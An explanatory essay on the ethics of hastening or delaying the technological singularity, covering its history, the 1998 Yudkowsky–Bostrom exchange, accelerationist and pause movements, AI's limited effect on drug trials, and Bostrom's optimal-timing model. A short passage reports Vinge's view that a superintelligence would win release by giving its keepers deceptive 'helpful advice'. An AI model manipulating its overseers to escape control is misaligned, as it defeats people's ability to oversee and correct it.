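# Should the technological singularity be hastened or delayed? The moral arguments

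## What does it mean to hasten or delay the singularity, and how did the moral question arise?

The technological singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people drive technological change faster than people can follow or predict. It has not happened, and some researchers doubt that it ever will. Those who expect it have long disagreed about whether to hasten, delay or prevent it. Supporters of haste usually point to the roughly 150,000 people who die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a far more capable mind might learn to treat. Others favour delay because such a mind might kill or disempower everyone.

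### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The underlying idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one reachable without a steep rise in difficulty. If the difficulty rises too quickly, improvement levels off and there is no explosion.

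Good's paper opens with a claim about timing: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the paper nearly always leave out this sentence. He connects it to the Cold War, when Good thought that only better thinking could rescue humanity from its problems. People who quote Good's remark about the last invention also tend to drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. In 1998, Good wrote in a biographical note for a computing award that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines' takeover.

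*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. John von Neumann had already spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", but he seems to have meant ordinary progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made the creation of superhuman intelligence central to the idea. He thought that forecasts based on what people can do would fail once something smarter was doing the inventing. He expected the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he considered included AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people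 and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. The later moral debate has mostly concerned AI.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also had little faith in confining the machine. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over what felt to it like years, find some "helpful advice" to give them that would also set it free. He thought strict built-in rules would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favor the rivals. Still, Vinge believed that people could choose the starting conditions, and he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

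If Vinge is right, relinquishment is hopeless and there is little point in asking whether it would be good. But his argument is a weak reason to ignore timing, because it shows only that one country cannot prevent the singularity by abstaining. Someone might still be able to shift the date by a year or a decade, and most of the moral argument is about shifts of that size.

### The terms of the choice

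A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a proposal to make an AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our capacity to control it. This gives alignment a deadline, which is why the speed of AI development matters. Even an aligned AI could lead to a bad outcome, since its developers might intend something bad.

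An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A world in which people survive but remain forever powerless under a machine's care could qualify. The *catastrophe probability*, informally p(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Published figures often measure something slightly different. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. His figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time, so his probability given a launch would have to be higher.

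People arguing about "speeding up" or "slowing down" often conflate choices with quite different downsides. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2035 if nobody tried to hasten or delay it.

*Acceleration* is any choice that makes the singularity come sooner. Governments could hasten it by paying for more computing power, and companies by spending less time on tests before training the next system.

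*Pacing* is slower progress without a stop. Researchers keep working and the systems keep improving, but the developers reach superintelligence in, say, 2040.

A *pause* is a temporary stop. If everyone halts for one year and then picks up where they left off, superintelligence arrives in 2036. A *moratorium* is a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met, such as scientists agreeing that they can control the system, so it has no fixed end date.

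*Relinquishment* is a decision never to build superintelligence. A moratorium has the same effect if the conditions for lifting it are never met, even if its supporters hoped for something else.

Pacing, pauses and moratoriums are all forms of delay, but an argument for one may not support another. At current death rates, about 55 million people would die during a one-year pause, and superintelligence could have prevented only some of those deaths, whereas relinquishment would give up everything superintelligence could ever have done for people. A single plan can also combine acceleration and delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

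### Whose lives count

How bad a delay or a catastrophe would be depends partly on who counts. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. For example, a woman who will otherwise die in 2037 of a disease that superintelligence could cure would live if the cure came in 2035, but not if it were delayed until 2040. The delay is worse for her, so a person-affecting view counts it as a loss.

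On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of everyone who will ever live counts, including people whose existence depends on our choices. For example, a girl might live happily in the year 2300 if humanity survives this century, but she will never exist if everyone dies in 2035. Unlike a person-affecting view restricted to people now alive, an impersonal view counts the life she would have had as part of the loss, along with the lives of everyone else who might have come after us.

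On the impersonal view, the woman with the disease still counts, but so do a very large number of possible future people, which is why people who hold this view have traditionally favored caution. But neither view settles the question of timing by itself. Someone who cares only about the living may still want a delay if it greatly improves living people's chances of surviving the singularity. If humanity is likely to destroy itself while it waits, someone who cares about every future generation may want to hurry. Both possibilities came up in an early argument about the singularity.

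### The 1998 exchange

In December 1998 the argument broke out between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical life extension and other ways of using technology to exceed human limits. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had argued that since nobody knows what objective morality requires, a rational debate has to use probabilities. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, took this reasoning to imply that people should cause a singularity no matter what.

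On 4 December, Bostrom (1998) objected that we do know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He suggested that another might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive into the world after the singularity, which would bear on "when and how hard to push for the singularity". If postponing the singularity by one year would dramatically increase the chance that all of us survive it, he felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right.

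Three hours later Yudkowsky (1998) asked whether Bostrom meant that people should push faster and harder, given that 150,000 people die every day. Advocates of acceleration now often cite that figure, but in this message it was close to an aside. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it came in the next thousand years or so, and that the tradeoff between time and probability was "all in favor of probability". He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer the singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. He added that he would have liked his grandparents to make it, "but delay hurts everyone."

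Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed about more than the tone of their messages suggests. Each was willing to wait for better odds. They disagreed about how waiting affects the odds, and much of that disagreement stemmed from their beliefs about superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that if the survival of present-day people really was a moral requirement, we could rely on superintelligent beings to recognize it and act on it. Human safety work would then have little to accomplish, and a delay would mostly give us more time to blow ourselves up. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that a superintelligence might know what is right but have no motive to do it. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a great concern for human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for. He allowed that "sooner is better" might be a good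 rule of thumb, but not that it held in every case.

On 6 December Yudkowsky maintained that circumstances might affect how much harm a delay does but could not turn the harm into a benefit. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over while trying to slow it down. He also thought Bostrom's remedy was dangerous, because programmers who built in a concern for human survival might define "human" badly and condemn people to endless lives that they could neither improve nor leave. The following day Bostrom proposed that people latch on to the truck as early as possible and get into the driver's seat. He admitted that getting the values wrong might be fatal, but he thought safeguards, such as letting humans overrule the system by democratic vote, could reduce the risk.

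Yudkowsky's worry about badly specified values has held up better than his confidence that a superintelligence would do without them, which he soon gave up. In a January 2001 message listing views he had changed, he wrote that a friendly superintelligence might take additional effort to create, which he had previously denied. This undercuts the 1998 argument, because if safety takes work, a delay that allows time for it can help. He also wrote that stopping the 150,000 daily deaths had been one of his primary moral drivers since he first heard the word "singularity", which is hard to reconcile with his having told Bostrom that he did not morally care about the date within a thousand years. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he criticized people who would skip safety work for fear that a less careful project would overtake them. He suspected that they could imagine a rival's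 headlines much more vividly than the deaths of six billion people at their own hands.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for a global ban. That year he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom, meanwhile, was publishing models that often favor speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, highlights Bostrom's retort that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die anyway without some great advance in medicine.

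Yudkowsky and Bostrom have roughly, but not exactly, swapped positions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favoring superintelligence eventually, so their ban is not quite relinquishment. Bostrom's models count only people who already exist, whereas his 2014 book *Superintelligence* called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had planned to analyze the impersonal case too but left it out for length, and that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered would have to take further factors into account.

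### The camps

The early *singularitarians*, including Yudkowsky, held that bringing about the singularity was the most valuable thing a person could do, partly because they thought saving lives was good at any age. Yudkowsky's *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* argues that if it is good to pull a six-year-old girl off the railroad tracks and to cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating disease, it would also be good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, if that were possible. Superintelligence looked like the quickest way to make it possible. As they grew more worried about the dangers, some singularitarians turned from hastening the singularity to making it safe, and the movement thus produced several of the best-known advocates of delay.

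The most prominent early defender of *relinquishment* was Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology can copy themselves, unlike nuclear weapons. These technologies also require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could misuse them. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a self-described optimist who gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy thought that defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the threats, so the only realistic option he saw was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He accepted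 that this might mean giving up near immortality.

Joy's favorite precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which later treaties extended. The precedent is imperfect, as he partly recognized, because germ weapons had no consumer market, while the technologies he feared were commercial from the start. Checking that nobody was developing them would also require inspections on an unprecedented scale. Critics soon replied, including Kurzweil (2000), who argued in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, dismissed Joy's thoughts about relinquishment as "unrealistic".

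*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022, largely among pseudonymous accounts, the best known of which was run by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its supporters see technological progress under free markets as a natural process that tends toward more intelligence, and they consider central control of AI a greater danger than AI itself. The investor Marc Andreessen put the moral argument bluntly in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. That accusation depends heavily on catastrophe being unlikely, because AI would save no one if it killed everyone. Opponents also apply the accelerationist label well beyond this movement. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom uses it for Bostrom's 2026 paper and for one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,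 and calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The *pause and ban movements* grew over the same few years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. Protesters founded PauseAI the same year. An October 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A conditional prohibition like this is a moratorium, and its signers can disagree about whether they would ever want the conditions to be met. By 2026 there were also proposals for pacing, which would slow development without stopping it.

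As of December 2026, there is no publicly known superintelligence. But AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, which is a partial version of the loop Good described in 1965. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

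## How much death and suffering could an earlier singularity prevent?

The humanitarian argument for haste starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. (Yudkowsky's 1998 figure of 150,000 is out of date because the world's population has since grown and aged.) Most die of disease, and most of those diseases become more common with age. If a superintelligence could cure disease and halt ageing, then bringing it forward by a year would save the people who would otherwise have died that year. Supporters of haste add that it is gravely wrong to let people die when we could save them.

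The argument also works only if hurrying does not make a catastrophe much more likely, a premise its supporters often leave out. Even someone who grants this might doubt that superintelligence would save so many people so soon, or suspect that something safer could save them.

### The case against waiting

The best-known version of the moral argument is Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon eats ten thousand old people a day, and eventually a hundred thousand. People have stopped trying to kill it. The king runs trains to deliver the victims on time, and his adviser on morality says it is a blessing that life is finite. When engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, the king is distraught because they could have done it five or ten years earlier.

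The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing, which he says kills about 70 people a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day. He points out that if a cure arrived in 25 years instead of 24, the extra deaths would exceed the population of Canada. He wants to extend healthy life, not add years of frailty at the end.

Bostrom's fable is about research on ageing and does not mention AI, but one scene is relevant to anyone applying it to superintelligence. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells the king that her team has checked everything three times and is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour and then tells her to check everything again.

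The king's decision makes sense even if the extra checks make a miss only slightly less likely. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year setback would mean about 146 million deaths, so waiting a week is justified if it lowers the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. The king could build another missile after a miss, but if a miss would kill everyone, in a kingdom with as many people as the Earth has now, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the week. The fable supports both starting early and checking carefully before the launch.

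Andreessen's charge of murder goes further than anything in the fable, and it is hard to accept. An official who delays a drug for another trial has not murdered the patients who die in the meantime, even if the trial was a mistake. The humanitarian argument does not depend on the charge, because failing to save someone can be gravely wrong without being murder. It is most clearly wrong when the rescue requires little sacrifice and endangers nobody else, and critics of haste deny that hastening the singularity meets those conditions. Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine.

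Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent include car crashes and wartime friendly fire. A self-driving car can avoid a crash without being smarter than every human scientist. His claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" is therefore too broad, since a government could delay superintelligence and still allow self-driving cars.

### A century of medicine in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what advanced AI could do for health. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The copies would work ten to a hundred times as fast as people, and could run laboratory equipment or tell human assistants which experiments to do. Such an AI would fall somewhat short of superintelligence. Amodei argues that it would not transform the world within days, because cells take time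 to grow and studies of people can take years.

Amodei thinks that biology would nonetheless speed up enormously, because so much of its progress comes from a few discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, a large enough group of brilliant researchers could work on many at once.

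Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very skeptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei's predictions include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei also suggests that people might live to 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. The trend is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and slowing ageing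 would take quite different methods.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect a century of progress in less than a decade, but they base this on a comparison of growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. AI adds little to the total while its share is small, but once its share is close to the human one, the total should start to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

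They do not expect every field to speed up equally. Mathematicians and computer scientists can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation, but other researchers, including those in their example of drug development, need slow or expensive experiments. A tenfold speed-up in technology overall might therefore mean a much smaller one in medicine, the field most important to the humanitarian argument.

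### What would still slow medicine down

IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that people dispute whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug, because the company that found it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Another candidate, rentosertib, is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

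A new drug normally has to pass three phases of trials in people. In Phase 1, researchers give it to between 20 and 100 people to check its safety and find the right dose. In Phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, and in Phase 3 they compare it with the alternatives in as many as 3,000. According to FDA figures given by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3. At these rates, only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

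AI has helped most with the stages of drug development that make the least difference to that total. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI can shorten the early search for a drug by 30 to 40 percent, but Santoro (2026) points out that finding molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part. AI-designed drugs have also tended to do better than others in Phase 1, although *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) warns that they may lose this advantage in later trials. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only about 8 to 10 in 100 would get through all three phases. Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate would do more, because twice as many drugs would succeed.

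*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender, likewise finds that better results around Phase 2 would help the most, and calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), Shaywitz, who worked on the review, explains that AI improves quickly when it gets fast, cheap and accurate feedback. A programmer can find out within seconds whether code runs, but a doctor may have to follow patients for years to find out whether a drug has slowed their dementia, and computing power cannot speed up the disease.

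Shaywitz also discusses the views of Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro. Koller expects AI to transform health eventually, but she thinks we understand too little about human disease for even a very clever AI to work out cures from what we already know. She says AI will be good at making keys, but often "for the wrong locks", until someone takes the measurements needed to understand disease better.

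These trials are poor evidence about superintelligence, because developers began work on the drugs years ago with much weaker AI. Amodei could also answer Koller that the AI he imagines would take the missing measurements itself. It would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse, but Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit. A drug that works very well can get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in two.

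This is a good reply for infections and many cancers, but ageing is harder because it happens over decades. To test a treatment quickly, researchers would need an early sign, perhaps something in the blood, that reliably predicts who will live longer. Shaywitz, who once worked on such signs at the drug company Merck, says validating them takes a lot of time and money because researchers must observe both the sign and the eventual outcome.

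Some of the wait for new cures comes from regulation rather than biology. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm regulators unless they changed their methods. He suggests that they prepare to accept smaller trials, and computer simulations in place of some animal tests. Shortening a cure's trials by a year would get it to patients just as early as building superintelligence a year sooner, without reducing the time available to make the superintelligence safe.

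After approval, someone still has to manufacture a cure and pay for it. Amodei is fairly optimistic about this stage because he thinks new medicines generally do get used. But doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, and it still kills more than a million people a year. A superintelligence might make cures so cheap that people stopped dying of curable diseases, but that is a further assumption, as much about politics as about science.

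### The cost of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people, so lowering its probability by 0.75 percentage points would save 62 million lives on average across the possible outcomes. A year's delay for safety work would therefore save more of the people now alive than it let die if it reduced the probability of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, but not if it reduced it only to 9.5 percent.

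The break-even figure is proportional to the share of deaths that superintelligence could prevent. Bostrom's 100,000 daily deaths from ageing were about two-thirds of the 150,000 total usually quoted at the time. If superintelligence could prevent two-thirds of today's deaths, a year's delay would result in about 41 million preventable deaths, and a risk reduction of half a percentage point would offset them.

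Now suppose that the cures could eventually prevent every death but took twenty years to spread, reaching an equal number of additional people each year. In the first year, a delay would lead to only about 1.5 million additional deaths. After ten years, that number would have grown to about 29 million.

| What superintelligence could prevent | Lives lost through a one-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
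|---|---|---|
| All deaths, immediately | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Two-thirds of deaths, immediately | 41 million | 0.50 percentage points |
| One-third of deaths, immediately | 21 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| All deaths, with cures spreading over 20 years (loss after 10 years) | 29 million | 0.36 percentage points |
| One-third of deaths, with cures spreading over 20 years (loss after 10 years) | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |

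The slow spread of cures helps the case for delay less than the table suggests, because it mostly postpones the loss of life that delay causes. If everything happens a year later, the lives lost still reach 62 million by the time everyone has the cures. The eventual total is smaller only if people use the extra year well, for instance by reforming trials and building clinics so that the cures spread faster, or if ordinary medicine would have saved some of the same people anyway.

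These estimates hold only if superintelligence works as hoped. If it would instead kill everyone, the people who die during a delay would not have lived much longer without the delay. To allow for this, one can multiply the number of deaths attributed to delay by the chance that the launch goes well. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss from a year's delay is about 50 million lives instead of 62 million, and the break-even figure drops from 0.75 to about 0.6 percentage points. With a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is about 6 million lives.

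Counting deaths also leaves a lot out. It treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal losses, but whether they are equal depends on how long people would live after the singularity. Estimating that requires a fuller model of life expectancy. A death count ignores the suffering of people who would survive the delay but spend it in pain or severe depression. Amodei estimates that addiction, schizophrenia and similar conditions leave hundreds of millions of people with a very low quality of life. If AI could help them, waiting would do more harm than the death toll indicates, even if nobody ever cures ageing.

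Still, 0.75 percentage points is small beside many estimates of the danger, such as Ord's figure of one in ten for the next hundred years. Someone who thinks the risk is that high, and wants to hurry for the sake of people now alive, would have to believe that a year of delay removes less than about a tenth of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He does so even though he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Two years of delay would mean at most about 124 million deaths that could have been prevented, which a 1.5 percentage point reduction in risk would offset.

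Amodei's own forecasts have become bolder. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the forecast to a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and notes that in 2024 he had said the timeline depended on powerful AI being developed. Amodei has an obvious financial interest in such predictions. In 2024 he worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits.

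### Could people be saved without superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, agree that superintelligence could be wonderful and that never building it would be a tragedy. They deny that delay would lead to more deaths, because they expect a superintelligence built in haste to kill "exactly the same people" it was supposed to save. Their conclusion follows if catastrophe is nearly certain, but for someone who puts its probability at 10 percent, the argument reduces the expected deaths from delay by only a tenth.

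Their other reply, which does not require such pessimism, is that sick and dying people have better options, and that anyone worried about them should speed those up instead. One option is ordinary medical research, including gene therapy and cancer vaccines. This research will save many people, but it would continue whether or not anyone hurried to build superintelligence, so the humanitarian argument for hurrying is about the people it would not save in time. If Amodei is right that researchers without advanced AI would need 50 to 100 years to match what AI could do in 5 to 10, most of today's adults would not live to see the results. More funding might shorten the wait, but nobody has shown that it could make research ten times faster.

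Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is an example that seems unlikely to take over the world. The same seems true of the AI described in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), which Moderna and Merck are using in a Phase 3 trial to choose targets in individual patients' tumors.

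But the evidence from drug trials weakens arguments on both sides. Primack and Rychlewski cite it against the claim that slowing the most advanced AI would delay life-saving medicines, noting that investors have put over $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and very few medicines have got past Phase 2. Much of that money went into tools of roughly the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. If narrow AI has not yet made drug development much more productive, it is not yet a good substitute for superintelligence. Amodei's hopes depend on an AI that does everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods, and it may be hard to build one that is brilliant at biology without being dangerous in other areas.

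Another, middle option is to keep using the general AI systems that already exist. A ban on building superintelligence could allow these systems to keep running, and medical researchers could spend years learning to use them better. The harm from a delay depends partly on how much of the benefit of superintelligence these systems could provide.

The last option is to preserve a person's brain soon after death, in the hope that future doctors could revive the person and restore their health. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely do this too, if the brain was preserved well enough. If they are right, people who die during a delay could still be revived later.

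Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, so it is hard to say how likely brain preservation is to work. It might fail because the process destroys something essential to memory or personality, or because the organization storing the brain goes bankrupt. A more immediate problem is that companies have preserved only several hundred people, while 62 million die each year. Even if half of the dying chose preservation and it had a 10 percent chance of working, it would on average save only 5 percent of those who died during a delay. Preservation may be a reasonable gamble for an individual, but it would take an enormous public program to substantially weaken the moral case against delay. It is also an argument for delay and not for relinquishment, since the preserved would be waiting for a technology that, on Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, a superintelligence could provide.

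## If only people now alive count, how much risk is worth taking?

Counting deaths leaves out how long people would live if superintelligence saved them. A 75-year-old who recovers from cancer may gain ten years, but if a superintelligence also cured ageing, the same person might gain centuries. Even a poor chance of surviving the singularity could therefore be worth more, in expected years, than an ordinary lifespan. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses this idea to look for the launch date that would give the most life, counting only people who already exist.

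Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Without surgery, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years, and a better surgeon might become available if they wait. Bostrom thinks surgery is a better comparison for building superintelligence than Russian roulette, which opponents often use, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas a patient who refuses the operation will still die of the disease.

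The comparison with surgery is imperfect, because a patient who dies leaves other people behind, while the worst outcome of a launch would leave nobody. That difference hardly matters if only people now alive count, but several of the objections to Bostrom's method are based on it.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

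If x is the probability of catastrophe, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching is better if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even at a 96 percent risk, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. That 56 is an average over a 96 percent chance that everyone dies that day and a 4 percent chance that they live, typically for many centuries.

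The threshold is so high because the potential gain is so large. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remained unsolved, people could expect 60 years instead of 40 and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If people lived to 150, as Amodei suggests they might, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left and the threshold would be 67 percent. Anyone who would accept a 90 percent risk on these grounds must be confident that superintelligence would nearly eliminate death from old age, or at least make life enormously better. Bostrom calculates that if success adds 20 years and makes life twice as good, the threshold rises from 33 to 67 percent, and if life becomes ten times as good, it rises to 93 percent.

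Even if a high risk is worth accepting, delaying the launch may be better if the delay would lower that risk. A patient who would otherwise die within a month might reasonably accept a 90 percent risk of dying in surgery, but it would be foolish to have the operation today if a surgeon arriving next week could halve the risk.

### Choosing a date

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m0 of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m1, or 1/1,400 a year. The probability of catastrophe is p0 if the launch happens today, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, to p0 × e^(−rt) after t years. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two.

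The number of years that people can expect to live if the launch happens after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

The first part of the formula is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The rest is their chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they gain if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

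t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the value in the square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help and the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The value in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.68. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.987, by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. In this model, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

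Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk that everyone will die falls to about 19 percent, even though that is still almost one in five. Each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the gain shrinks as the risk falls. The first year removes about 5 percentage points, which is well worth the deaths of 2.5 percent of the population. Once the risk is down to 19 percent, another year removes just under 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and a launch would have had an 81 percent chance of saving them, so the expected loss is about 2 percent of the population, which is no longer outweighed by the gain.

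The formula also implies that people should launch when the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), however high it started. Someone who thinks the risk is 95 percent today should wait longer than someone who thinks it is 50 percent, but if both expect it to fall by 10 percent a year, both should launch when it reaches 19 percent.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for a wide range of cases, including these:

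| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
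| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

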